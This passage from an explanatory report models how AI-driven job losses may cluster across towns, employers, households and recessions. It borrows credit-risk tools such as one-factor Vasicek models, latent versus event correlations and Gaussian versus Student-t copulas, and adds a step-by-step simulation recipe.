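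| Outcome | False findings, treating zones as independent | False findings, allowing for links within states |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in work | 48.5% | 38.1% |
| Share in manufacturing jobs | 55.7% | 44.8% |
| Share in other jobs | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Average weekly wage | 47.3% | 34.2% |

In the first row, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.00 across the 30,000 trials, but the usual formula typically put it at 0.73. An estimate counts as real in the test if it is more than 1.43 from zero, which is 1.96 times the formula's figure. With a standard deviation of 2.00, nearly half of the estimates are at least that far from zero.

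The true variance was therefore about 7.5 times what the formula implied. Correlation multiplies the variance of total job losses by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, which for 722 zones comes to 7.5 when the average correlation is only about 0.009. The comparison is rough, since the correlation here is between the zones' contributions to an estimate and not between job losses. But weak links between towns evidently add up, as weak links between workers do. In this test, 722 zones provided about as much information as 96 independent ones.

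Adão and colleagues derived a formula that groups the errors by industry instead of by state. If every zone had only one industry, the formula would put all the furniture towns in one group. In the placebo tests, it brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. When they applied it to the actual China shock, the confidence intervals became 23% to 66% wider, but the effects remained statistically significant. In another well-known application, an estimate of how local wages respond to changes in employment, the intervals hardly changed. Assuming independence can therefore make a result look much more certain than it is without making it wrong, though sometimes the assumption makes little difference.

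The problem could be harder to fix for AI. The new formula assumes that shocks are independent between industries, or at least between groups of industries. But one new model can affect programmers, claims clerks and paralegals in the same month. Putting all of those occupations into one group would leave few groups, and Adão and colleagues found that their method produced too many false findings when there were few industries or one was much larger than the others. A forecaster can at least repeat the placebo test with AI data. If random shocks to occupations appear to affect local employment a third of the time, a real estimate from the same method deserves little confidence.

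### What carries over to AI

The China shock was slower than the job losses in most AI forecasts. Chinese goods made up 0.7% of the manufactured goods that Americans bought in 1991, 2.0% in 2000 and 7.9% in 2007, and the exposed zones took more than a decade after 2000 to regain the jobs they had lost. Digital Planet's projection covers two to five years. If AI displaced people that quickly, the forecast period would end long before a similar recovery could begin, so the forecast should not assume one. The recovery after 2010 also came during a long national expansion and might not have happened in a weaker economy.

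Education could make the effects of AI milder or worse. Graduates lost less work than other people in the China shock, and workers without a college education are the least likely to move, according to the 2013 study. Though Silicon Valley was highly exposed to Chinese competition in computer hardware, it gained so many well-paid jobs outside manufacturing that the 2025 study excluded it as an outlier. But the exposed zones recovered largely by adding graduates to the workforce, and AI could weaken that source of recovery if it reduces demand for graduates.

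The effect on a town also depends on the kind of work lost. A furniture factory sells to the whole country and brings money into its town, which residents spend in local shops. A call centre or an insurer's claims office does the same, so closing one could do similar damage to those shops. AI also affects office work that serves local people, such as a clinic's reception desk or a school district's payroll office. Clinics and schools were among the employers that grew most after the China shock, and they may hire fewer people if AI does more of their paperwork. The effect on the rest of the town is probably smaller, though, because a clinic that automates its reception desk stays open, while a furniture factory that loses to imports may close.

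The China shock gives little reason to expect that displaced workers will move to where the jobs are. By 2019, in the zone with 100,000 working-age residents, about 290 fewer people than expected had left for jobs elsewhere, and about 580 fewer had arrived from other zones. Autor and colleagues suggest that people may lack the money to move or want to stay near family, and that government benefits and cheaper housing may make staying easier. They also suggest that the places people might have moved to may have been losing jobs too. AI could make that problem worse because its effects are spread more evenly across places. Unless evidence on office workers shows otherwise, forecasters should assume that most displaced people and their partners will look for work in the same zone.

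## How job losses coincide within and across firms

The furniture towns in the China shock lost jobs together because their factories faced the same competitor. Job losses also coincide for reasons unrelated to geography. An employer may cut hundreds of jobs in one decision, many employers may respond to the same technology or recession, and one employer's cuts may take customers away from its suppliers and nearby shops. A forecaster needs to separate these causes because each requires different data, and because job losses at some firms reduce losses at others.

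### One decision, many jobs

Suppose that every year an employer has a 5% chance of automating some of its work and laying off 40% of its staff, chosen at random. (Researchers often define a mass layoff as a cut of 30% or more within a year.) Each worker's risk is then 2%. But if one worker has lost a job, the employer must have automated, so a co-worker's risk is 40%. When two workers face the same risk p, the definition of event correlation simplifies to

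event correlation = (co-worker's risk once the first has lost a job − p) / (1 − p).

In this example it is (0.40 − 0.02) / 0.98, or 0.39.

That figure is plausible. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, 32.6% of displaced long-tenured workers lost their jobs because a plant or company closed or moved. If a closure costs everyone at the workplace their job, a displaced worker's colleague has at least a 33% chance of losing theirs too, compared with an average yearly risk of about 1.5%. That implies an event correlation of at least 0.3 between co-workers, several times higher than for most couples. The estimate is rough, since some workers follow a plant that moves, and AI may close fewer workplaces than past shocks did. The same correlation applies to couples who share an employer.

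### Why large employers do not average out

If a town has many small employers that decide independently, cuts at some of them coincide with calm at the rest, and the town's total hardly varies. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that this reasoning fails when a few firms are very large. The paper concerns national output, but the formula works equally well for jobs. If employers' rates of job loss are independent and equally variable, then

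variance of the town's loss rate = variance of one employer's loss rate × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where each s is one employer's share of the town's jobs.

The table compares two towns with 10,000 jobs each. Every employer has the same 5% chance of cutting 40% of its staff.

| | 1,000 employers with 10 staff each | One employer with 2,000 staff and 800 with 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared job shares | 0.001 | 0.0408 |
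| Expected jobs lost in a year | 200 | 200 |
| Standard deviation | 28 | 176 |
| 99th percentile | About 270 | About 980 |

The employer with 20% of the jobs contributes 0.2², or 0.04, to the sum of squares, while the 800 small employers contribute only 0.0008 in total. The second town loses about 160 jobs in 19 years out of 20 and about 960 in the other year.

The sum of squared shares is also the chance that two workers picked at random have the same employer. Multiplying it by the co-worker correlation of 0.39 gives the average event correlation across the town, which is 0.016 with the large employer and 0.0004 without it. A forecaster can use either number directly in the formula for the variance of total job losses.

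One company's decision can also cause job losses in distant towns at about the same time. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) reports that Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream planned to lay off 1,095 workers in Bakersfield, California, and 448 in Tulare, California, on December 19, 2026, and 803 in Laurel, Maryland, a day later. Whatever the company's reasons, a map of AI exposure would not have shown a link between the job losses in Bakersfield and Laurel.

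Gabaix calculated that firms' independent ups and downs cancel out less across a whole country than is usually argued, because firm sizes are so unequal. If each firm's sales typically vary by 12% a year, these independent changes would move national output by only 0.012% in an economy of a million equal firms, but by 0.63% with the actual sizes of US firms in 2008. Firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is about half the size of the largest, the third about a third, and so on. Going from a thousand to a million firms makes output about 32 times steadier if the firms are equal, but only about twice as steady under Zipf's law.

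Gabaix found that changes specific to each of the 100 largest US firms explain about a third of the variation in output growth. Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean's *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations* covers all French firms from 1990 to 2007. In that data, shocks specific to one firm contributed about as much to fluctuations in total sales as shocks shared across a sector or the country.

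Both studies measure sales, and large firms usually have a smaller share of jobs than of sales, so the effect on national job losses is probably weaker than the effect on output. The effect on jobs matters most in a town with one dominant employer, and a forecaster can often find that employer's head count in a local newspaper.

### The same tools at the same time

In the best case, firms decide independently when to cut jobs, but companies that buy AI from the same few suppliers could all become able to automate the same work in the same month. In *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, says that many of the companies it works with run on Microsoft software and approve Microsoft's Copilot assistant, while IT staff rely on Claude and ChatGPT. Payroll and personnel systems such as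 Workday and ADP are also adding AI, so one software update can reach thousands of payroll departments. This is anecdotal evidence that firms share tools, but it does not show that they cut jobs at the same time.

Businesses have so far adopted AI at different times. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites Census Bureau surveys in which 3.7% of US businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10% did by October 2025. When asked about using AI in any part of the business, 17% said they did in November 2025 and 24% in October 2026. At that pace, about 7% of businesses start using AI each year. These figures count every business equally, whatever its size, so the share of workers whose employers use AI could be much higher.

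The timing of automation across firms affects how often couples lose both jobs at once. Suppose a couple works for two different insurers, each of which will automate its claims office at some point in the next ten years. If each insurer picks its year at random, the chance that they pick the same year is 10%. If both are waiting for the same AI model to become good enough, they will probably automate within months of each other. The couple is then much more likely to lose both jobs at around the same time, even though each partner's risk over the decade is the same in both cases.

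Esposito and Zhang simulated how much the speed of adoption affects the whole economy. In their model, AI computing becomes 50% more efficient and starting a new project takes founders less effort. Existing firms can save labour immediately but need time to find customers for extra output, so paid hours fall before they recover.

| How quickly the efficiency gain spreads | Largest fall in paid hours |
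|---|---|
| All at once | 4.6% |
| Over two years, if existing firms expand slowly | 1.1–1.9% |
| Over seven years | 0.23% |

The same improvement therefore does about twenty times as much damage at its worst point if every firm adopts it at once. US payrolls up to early 2026 show no fall like the one in the first row, and Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the last row from no effect using these data. The data therefore provide little evidence about what a sudden jump in adoption would do.

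### Automation in recessions

A recession could cause that jump. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) that essentially all of the fall in US employment in routine occupations, such as clerical and assembly work, happened during economic downturns. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn studied online job advertisements in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018). They found that employers in the cities that the 2007–09 recession hit hardest raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and kept them higher until at least the end of 2015. Those employers also invested more in equipment, which suggests that they used the recession to reorganise work.

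Some of this pattern reflects the business cycle rather than automation. Foote and Ryan (2015), in *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, found that middle-skill jobs have traditionally risen and fallen more with the economy than other jobs, partly because volatile industries employ many middle-skill workers. Factories and builders lay people off in every recession, whether or not they automate. The cause matters less when forecasting joint losses in general, because the workers lose their jobs in the same year either way, but it matters more when forecasting losses from AI, because office work in insurance or administration is less cyclical than construction.

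If AI job losses bunched in recessions, more couples would lose both jobs in the same year, even if the decade's total stayed the same. When each partner has a 9% risk spread evenly over ten years, the chance that both lose a job in the same year is 0.08%. If 80% of that risk fell in two recession years, the chance would be 0.26%, more than three times as high. Ordinary layoffs would also peak in those two years and raise the chance further.

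The US has not had a recession since generative AI came into wide use. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers missed an expected gain of 90,000 jobs, but unemployment fell to 4%. Studies of AI and employment since 2022 therefore describe adoption in a fairly healthy economy, and forecasters should expect job-loss correlations from those years to be too low for a weak economy.

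### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Its figures are the nearest thing to a running count of layoffs caused by AI. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) counts 54,836 cuts attributed to AI in 2025, and Human Resources Director gives 112,713 for January to July 2026. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data, gives 20,992 for November and 142,393 for January to November, which leaves about 8,700 for August to October.

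| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4,600 |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 16,100 |
| August–October 2026 | About 8,700 | 2,900 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 21,000 |

A few large employers account for much of the extreme unevenness in the monthly totals, so it is weaker evidence of a common cause than it looks. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) lists about 30,000 cuts at Oracle, 16,000 at Amazon and 11,000 at Dell in the first quarter of 2026, mostly attributed to restructuring around AI. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, and the insurer Allstate also tied cuts to AI.

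Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, recorded 16,807 cuts in consumer products that month, the most since at least 2012. Insurers announced 5,711, breaking their previous record from November 2008. Announced cuts in Ohio rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble is based in Cincinnati, so its cuts probably account for most of that increase, although the jobs may be elsewhere.

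Forecasters should count the firms that cite AI as well as the jobs. If one company announces 15,000 cuts, they come from a single decision, and next month's figure may be close to zero. If 150 companies announce 100 cuts each, a shared cause is affecting all of them. November had some of both, because the companies citing AI now include insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology firms, as Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) notes.

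The figures rely on reasons that employers choose to announce and nobody checks. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as acknowledging the practice. If blaming AI becomes fashionable, many firms will cite it at around the same time, even for cuts with unrelated causes.

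Investors may encourage the fashion, but the evidence conflicts. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* also cites press reports that share prices often rise when a company presents cuts as part of an AI strategy. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a study in which shares fell over the following months at 56% of companies that announced staff cuts. Both can be true, since a share price can rise on the day of the announcement and fall later. Neither finding shows that shareholder pressure makes firms cut jobs at the same time.

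Announcements are also a poor guide to when people lose their jobs. Procter & Gamble's cuts will take until 2030, and some may come through attrition. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reported that new claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000 in early December, the lowest since 1969, even though announced cuts had just risen by 71% in a month. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in 2026 equal about 6% of the roughly 2.5 million Americans displaced in an average year. The AI count also leaves out firms that use AI to avoid hiring or prefer not to mention it. It is most useful as an early sign of which industries are changing, and forecasters should not use it to estimate a correlation.

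### Customers, suppliers and shops

One firm's cuts can cause job losses at others that have no plans to automate. In the French data, links between firms that buy from and sell to one another contributed about three times as much to swings in total sales as the size of the largest firms did. Automation should affect suppliers less than a closure does, because an insurer that automates its claims office still needs premises, power and software. But it may stop paying temp agencies and outside call centres, and its former staff will spend less in local shops.

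By one estimate, each factory job lost in the China shock came with about 0.3 lost jobs elsewhere in the commuting zone. For people with no college education, the ratio was about 0.9. Enrico Moretti, in *Local Multipliers* (2010), found a larger effect in growing US cities, where each new manufacturing job led to about 1.6 jobs in local services.

If the large employer in the example lays off 800 people, these ratios imply between 240 and 1,280 further losses. The lower half of that range seems safer for a forecast because Moretti measured cities gaining jobs. A growing city attracts new residents who also spend money, whereas most people who lose a job stay in the area and keep buying groceries. Both estimates also cover about a decade, so much less of the effect would appear within a year.

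Many of these further losses fall on people whose work AI barely affects, such as a claims clerk's partner who manages a restaurant nearby, so comparing the partners' occupations would again miss the link.

### When one firm's loss is another's gain

Competition can cause some firms to gain jobs while others lose them. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which firms that adopt robots become more productive and employ more people, possibly at the expense of their competitors. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found this in France in *Competing with Robots* (2020). Only 598 of 55,390 manufacturing firms adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms had 20% of manufacturing jobs. The adopters grew while their competitors shrank, and total employment in their industries fell.

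These opposite movements make the firms' combined employment steadier. Suppose two rivals' yearly job changes each have a standard deviation of 100. If the changes are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 141. With a correlation of −0.5 it falls to 100, and with +0.5 it rises to 173. A forecaster who assumed that firms in the same industry always lose jobs together would therefore overstate the swings in that industry's employment.

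Early evidence on AI is similar. Esposito and Zhang cite data from Revelio Labs, which tracks online professional profiles, showing that firms that had adopted AI were adding staff faster than those that hadn't. This may only mean that growing firms are more willing to try AI. The advantage of adopting AI also depends on rivals not having adopted it, so it should shrink as AI use spreads from 24% of businesses towards most of them. Negative correlations measured now could then disappear just as the number of firms able to cut jobs peaks.

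The offset helps employment totals more than it helps households, even while it lasts, because household hardship depends on gross job losses. Whether the adopter hires its rival's former staff depends on where it is and what skills it is looking for.

### New jobs arrive after the losses

The length of a forecast affects how much of the offsetting job growth it captures. Esposito and Zhang studied 84 US industries during the spread of computers, comparing firms that existed before 1977 with those that started later. By 1982, in industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation than average, the older firms had lost an extra 5.0% of the industry's 1978 employment and newer firms had added an extra 0.8%, replacing about a sixth of the loss. By 1998 the figures were 9.4% and 5.9%, so newer firms had replaced nearly two-thirds. The early loss is well measured, but the 1998 estimates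 are so imprecise that the offset could be much larger or smaller.

Since ChatGPT appeared, workplaces that already existed have shrunk by 13.6% of 2019 employment, no faster than in the three years before, and new workplaces have added more jobs than these lost. Losses were slightly larger in industries more exposed to language models (14.7% compared with 12.5%), but the difference is well within the margin of error. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10–20% more new firms in industries where AI helps founders most, though those firms have barely begun to appear in payroll data.

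A forecast for the next two to five years will therefore show more clustering than a twenty-year forecast of the same change, because many established firms will have net losses at once and there will be few new employers to offset them. Correlations between firms' net losses at one horizon don't apply at the other. The short horizon usually matters more to displaced workers, because their savings rarely last until the new firms start hiring, and in the China shock the jobs at new firms went mostly to other people.

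## Combining the correlations in one model

A claims clerk married to a colleague shares a home, a town, an employer and perhaps an occupation with that person, so the correlations for these links overlap. Banks have a similar problem with loans, and the model they use for it needs little change to work for jobs. It splits each person's risk into parts shared with others and a part specific to that person.

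### One shared influence

The simplest version has a single shared part. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, applied it to a large pool of loans, where a borrower defaults if the value of its assets falls below its debts. For jobs, each worker has a hidden risk score instead:

risk score = √λ × shared part + √(1 − λ) × personal part.

The shared part is the same for everyone and could represent the pace at which employers adopt AI. The personal part differs from worker to worker and covers everything else. Both are random draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. λ is the latent correlation between any two workers' scores. The square roots keep the spread of the scores the same whatever λ is.

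A worker loses their job if the score exceeds a threshold, t, which depends only on that worker's own risk. For a worker with a 5% risk, t is 1.645, because 5% of the bell curve lies above that point. For a 1% risk, t is 2.326.

For any given value of the shared part, workers lose their jobs independently of one another, so in a large workforce the personal parts average out. The share of workers displaced then depends only on the shared part:

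displaced share = Φ((√λ × shared part − t) / √(1 − λ)),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of the bell curve that lies below x. The shared part exceeds 2.326 one time in a hundred, so putting 2.326 into the formula gives the 99th percentile of job losses.

With an average risk of 5% and a latent correlation of 0.10, the shared part adds 0.316 × 2.326, or 0.736, to everyone's score in the one-in-a-hundred case. A worker then loses their job if √0.90 times their personal part is more than 1.645 − 0.736, or 0.909. This happens when their personal part is above 0.909 / √0.90, or 0.958, so 16.9% of workers lose their jobs. When the shared part is zero, 4.1% do.

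| Latent correlation | Event correlation | Median share displaced | 99th percentile | Chance that two given workers both lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.2% | 0.25% |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 4.6% | 12.4% | 0.31% |
| 0.10 | 0.026 | 4.1% | 16.9% | 0.37% |
| 0.20 | 0.058 | 3.3% | 25.0% | 0.52% |

The table illustrates the case of 100,000 workers with an average yearly risk of 5%, and is not a forecast. That risk is more than three times the current US rate of displacement for all reasons.

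The distribution is lopsided, so a forecaster can't calculate the 99th percentile from the standard deviation as for a normal distribution. At a latent correlation of 0.10, the standard deviation of the displaced share is 3.5 percentage points. Adding 2.326 standard deviations to the average gives 13.1%, but the model's 99th percentile is 16.9%. The error grows further out in the tail. In one of Vasicek's examples, with an average default rate of 1% and a latent correlation of 0.4, the loss exceeded once in a thousand cases is 11 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution.

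### Converting between the two correlations

The first two columns of the table are easy to confuse. When the average risk is 5%, a latent correlation of 0.10 corresponds to an event correlation of only about 0.026. To convert, a forecaster first uses the two-variable normal distribution in a statistics package to find the chance that both scores are above the threshold, which here is 0.371%. Subtracting the 0.25% expected under independence and dividing by 5% × 95% gives 0.026.

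The event correlation produced by a given latent correlation depends on the average risk. A latent correlation of 0.10 gives an event correlation of 0.051 if each worker has a 20% risk, but only 0.009 if each has a 1% risk. Company defaults show the same pattern. *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk* (Frey and McNeil, 2003) fitted a one-factor model to the default records of companies that Standard & Poor's rated between 1981 and 2000. The event correlation was 0.0002 among A-rated companies, which almost never default, and 0.033 among those in the lowest group, a fifth of which default each year. These event correlations differ by a factor of about 150, but they convert to latent correlations of about 0.03 and 0.06, which differ only by a factor of two.

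Latent correlations are better than event correlations for carrying over from one kind of event to another. Shore and Sinai's event correlations for spouses are 0.051 when they work in different occupations and 0.215 when they work in the same one. At the unemployment rates of the couples in their data, which were between 5% and 13%, these convert to latent correlations of about 0.14 and 0.48. Wrongly assuming a 5% risk for everyone would give 0.18 and 0.52.

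Suppose each partner now has a 1% risk of displacement. If the losses were independent, the chance that both lose their jobs would be 0.01%. Latent correlations of 0.14 for couples in different occupations and 0.48 for couples who share one give event correlations of about 0.014 and 0.11, which raise that chance to 0.024% and 0.12%. Using 0.051 and 0.215 directly as the event correlations would give 0.06% and 0.22%, roughly twice as much.

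### Adding occupations, regions, employers and households

If workers' scores have only one shared part, a couple is no more closely linked than two strangers at opposite ends of the country. A forecaster can fix this by splitting the score into more parts. Each part is a separate draw from the bell curve, multiplied by the square root of its share, and the shares add up to 1. The latent correlation between two workers is the sum of the shares of the parts they have in common.

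The shares below are one plausible set.

| Part | Share | Who has it in common | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 0.08 | Everyone | Published scenarios for AI job losses |
| Occupation | 0.05 | People in the same occupation, anywhere | Judgement |
| Region | 0.02 | People in the same commuting zone | Slightly above what AI exposure maps imply |
| Employer | 0.60 | Colleagues | Closures and mass layoffs |
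| Household | 0.05 | Partners | Couples' unemployment records |
| Personal | 0.20 | Nobody | The remainder |

Two partners who work for different employers in different occupations have a latent correlation of 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.05, or 0.15. If they share an employer, the correlation is 0.75. In the next table, each worker has a 5% risk of job loss.

| What two workers share, besides the country | Latent correlation | Event correlation | Chance that both lose their jobs |
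|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.34% |
| Region | 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.37% |
| Region and household | 0.15 | 0.041 | 0.44% |
| Region, household and occupation | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.52% |
| Region, household and employer | 0.75 | 0.41 | 2.2% |
| All of these | 0.80 | 0.47 | 2.5% |

These shares roughly reproduce the measured correlations. Shore and Sinai's data cover four calm years, so the comparison leaves out the national part. If 9% of couples in different occupations and 47% of couples in the same occupation work for the same employer, the shares give average event correlations of about 0.056 and 0.20, close to the measured 0.051 and 0.215. For two colleagues in the same occupation who each have a 1.5% risk of displacement, they give about 0.33, in line with the estimate of at least 0.3 from plant closures.

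Other sets of shares would fit about as well, but the choice affects the modelled chance of a national disaster. Raising the occupation share until couples in the same occupation reached a correlation of 0.48 without the employer part would also link every claims clerk in the country to every other. That would greatly increase the chance of a national disaster based on evidence about spouses. Any correlation between partners that a forecaster can't trace to a wider group belongs in the household part, which affects only two people.

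The household part of the correlation raises a couple's chance of losing both jobs but has almost no effect on total national job losses. The national part is much smaller than the employer part, but on its own it puts the 99th percentile of job losses across the whole workforce at about 15%.

In a town with many small employers and a wide mix of occupations, only the national and regional parts of the correlation apply to all workers. They add up to 0.10, so the 99th percentile of the share of jobs lost is about 17%. If a single employer has a fifth of the jobs, the 99th percentile rises to about 22%, although the average risk is still 5%.

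### Running the simulation

No simple formula covers a model that combines these correlations, so a forecaster has to simulate it. Gordy (2002) showed that a loan adds the same amount to a bank's extreme losses, regardless of the bank's other loans, only if the loans share a single risk factor and no loan makes up more than a tiny share of the total. Regional factors break the first condition, and large employers effectively break the second.

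1. List the workers, with each one's probability of displacement, occupation, region, employer and household. Convert each probability into a threshold, t.
2. Draw one random number from the bell curve for the country, one for each occupation, one for each region, one for each employer and one for each household.
3. For each worker, multiply the five numbers that apply by the square roots of their shares and add them up. Subtract t, divide by the square root of the personal share, and apply Φ. The result is that worker's chance of displacement in this run.
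4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each worker. The worker loses their job if it is below that chance.
5. Record the total number of losses, the number in each region, and the number of couples in which both partners lost their jobs.
6. Repeat from step 2 many times and sort the results. With 10,000 runs, the 99th percentile is roughly the 100th-largest total.

Calculating each person's chance of job loss first, as in step 3, is much faster than simulating every hidden score, and Frey and McNeil recommend it for large pools of loans. The simulation also needs enough runs to estimate the 99th percentile reliably. At a 5% average risk and a latent correlation of 0.10, an estimate from 10,000 runs would usually fall between 16.3% and 17.6%, while one from 1,000 runs would depend on only the ten highest results.

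Forecasters can easily get the inputs wrong in two ways. The probabilities in step 1 should be averages over all the AI scenarios, not those of the central scenario, because the draws in step 2 only spread outcomes around the average. And in a forecast for several years, each year's national number should depend partly on the previous year's. If it were drawn afresh every year, good years would tend to cancel out bad ones, and the whole period would look safer than it should.

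### Setting the shares from past layoffs

The obvious way to estimate the regional and national shares is from past variation in layoff rates. For the national share, a forecaster applies the formula for an uncertain average rate to the year-to-year variance of the national rate, then converts the resulting event correlation into a latent correlation. For the regional share, the forecaster does the same calculation with the variance of regional rates around each year's national rate.

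Suppose yearly layoffs average 1.5% of workers, the national rate has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and regional rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points around it. The national event correlation is 0.004² / (0.015 × 0.985), or 0.0011, and the regional one is 0.0006. The corresponding latent correlations are about 0.011 and 0.006.

In a small region, one plant closure can look like a regional shock. A forecaster whose model already has an employer part would count the closure twice, so it is best to remove large closures from the data first. Chance also adds variation. Even if all losses are independent, the yearly job-loss rate in a region of 10,000 workers has a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points.

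The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision used a similar method for personal loans. It took the average and standard deviation of yearly losses and looked for the latent correlations that would produce them. It settled on 0.15 for mortgages, 0.04 for credit cards and similar borrowing, and between 0.03 and 0.16 for other personal loans, depending on the borrower's risk. The mortgage figure is high partly because mortgages last a long time. People often default because they have lost their job, so these correlations are a rough guide to the plausible range for job losses.

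The main weakness of the method is that each year provides only one observation of the national factor, however many workers are in the data. Frey and McNeil tested how much this matters by simulating 20 years of defaults with a known correlation and then estimating that correlation, 5,000 times over. For companies with a 19% default rate, the typical error in the event correlation was about a third of its true value. For companies with an average default rate of about 1%, which are closer to the case of displacement, it was between 48% and 63%, depending on the method and the type of data.

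Real data are probably worse for estimating the correlation than these invented years, which were independent of one another. The last 20 years of US data contain only two recessions, one of them a pandemic shutdown, and generative AI was not in wide use during either. Calm years give a low correlation, and a forecaster can't tell from those years alone whether it is too low.

Past data can also mislead a forecaster about which people are at risk. Hurlin and Pérignon (2026), in *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, tested synthetic mortgages designed to resemble the French market. The borrowers with the best credit scores tend to have stable, well-paid jobs, which are also the most exposed to AI. As AI adoption increased, the capital that banks would need rose six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest. Because the data is synthetic, this doesn't show that safe borrowers will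 default. But a model built on past job losses could make the same mistake and assign most of the risk to factory workers and very little to accountants.

### AI scenarios as a national factor

Past layoffs are a poor guide to AI, so the national share has to come mainly from the range of published forecasts. Weighting Digital Planet's slow, central and fast scenarios gave an event correlation of 0.025 between any two workers, which corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.08. The national share in the table comes from this latent correlation, which is about seven times the 0.011 in the layoff example.

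The employment data allow for a similar amount of uncertainty. Under Meng and Chen's main limit, employment could fall by up to about 9% if workers came to use AI for a quarter of their hours. Treating every value in that range as equally likely gives a latent correlation of about 0.07. The range is for net employment, not displacement, so the correlation's agreement with the 0.08 may be partly luck.

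A forecaster can simulate the three scenarios by picking one at random in each run, or replace them with a bell-curve factor that has the same spread. Both methods give the same average and correlation, but their tails differ. National losses can never be much above the fast scenario's 12.9% when there are only three scenarios, while the bell curve puts the 99th percentile at 19.6%. The first figure is probably too low, because Digital Planet's fast case describes rapid adoption, not the worst that could happen. The second depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody has been able to test against data on AI.

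### When the bell curve understates joint losses

A copula is a rule for joining separate risks. It determines how often job losses coincide without changing each worker's own probability. A forecaster who draws all the parts of the score from bell curves is using the Gaussian copula. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) describes how banks used the same family of models to estimate losses on pools of loans and bonds. The title is a nickname the model acquired after the 2008 crisis.

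Suppose the mortgages in a pool have an average default risk of 5%, and a senior claim on the pool pays in full unless more than 15% of them default. The chance of a loss on the claim is 0.2% at a latent correlation of 0.05, 1.8% at 0.10 and 5.4% at 0.20. An analyst who put the correlation at 0.05 when it was really 0.10 would understate the risk of a loss by a factor of about eight, even with a perfect estimate of the average default risk.

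Banks then pooled these claims and sold claims on the new pools. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) drew on 87 interviews and found that separate groups, for instance within the rating agencies, evaluated the two kinds of security by different methods, although the two were built in much the same way. A nationwide fall in house prices could damage both. A forecaster who models couples in one spreadsheet and regional budgets in another could similarly leave out the national factor that links them.

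A Gaussian copula can be a problem even when the correlation is right, because it treats losses as closer to independent when events are rarer. At a latent correlation of 0.20, the event correlation is 0.058 for events with a 5% chance, 0.024 for those with a 1% chance and 0.006 for those with a 0.1% chance. If a severe shock would make workers' outcomes more alike than a mild one would, the event correlation should rise as events become rarer, not fall.

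The usual alternative is the Student-t copula. The forecaster multiplies all the scores in a run by the same random number, which is usually near 1 but occasionally much larger, and raises the threshold so that each worker's own risk stays the same. When the number is large, many workers cross the threshold at once. This happens more often when a setting called the degrees of freedom is low, and very high values give the Gaussian copula again.

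Frey and McNeil (2001), in *Modelling Dependent Defaults*, ran 100,000 simulations with each copula on pools of 10,000 borrowers. The table shows the 99th percentile of the number of defaults.

| Average default risk | Latent correlation | Gaussian | Student-t, 50 degrees of freedom | Student-t, 10 | Student-t, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 0.092 | 2,206 | 2,400 | 3,067 | 3,916 |
| 0.5% | 0.038 | 157 | 261 | 589 | 1,074 |

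The one-factor formula gives 22.1% for the Gaussian case in the first row, matching the simulation. For the rarer defaults in the second row, the choice of copula changes the answer by a factor of almost seven.

Much of that gap comes from a difference in event correlation, since at the same latent correlation any two borrowers are more likely to default together under the Student-t copula than under the Gaussian. When Frey and McNeil gave the models the same average risk and event correlation, the 99th percentile in the 7.5% group was 2,214 with the Gaussian copula and 2,181 with a Student-t copula with 20 degrees of freedom. Hamerle and Rösch similarly found in *Misspecified copulas in credit risk models* that using the wrong copula can bias the estimated parameters while the loss forecast remains adequate.

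To estimate the 99th percentile, a forecaster should focus more on matching the event correlation, which comes from the observed spread of layoff rates, than on choosing the copula. Borrowing a latent correlation from a study that used a different copula is a more serious mistake than choosing the wrong copula. The Student-t version is most useful as a stress test, especially for employers. In the simulations in *A theoretical argument why the t-copula explains credit risk contagion*, a Gaussian copula linked the firms' revenues, but the joint extremes fitted the Student-t copula better because the firms did business with one another.

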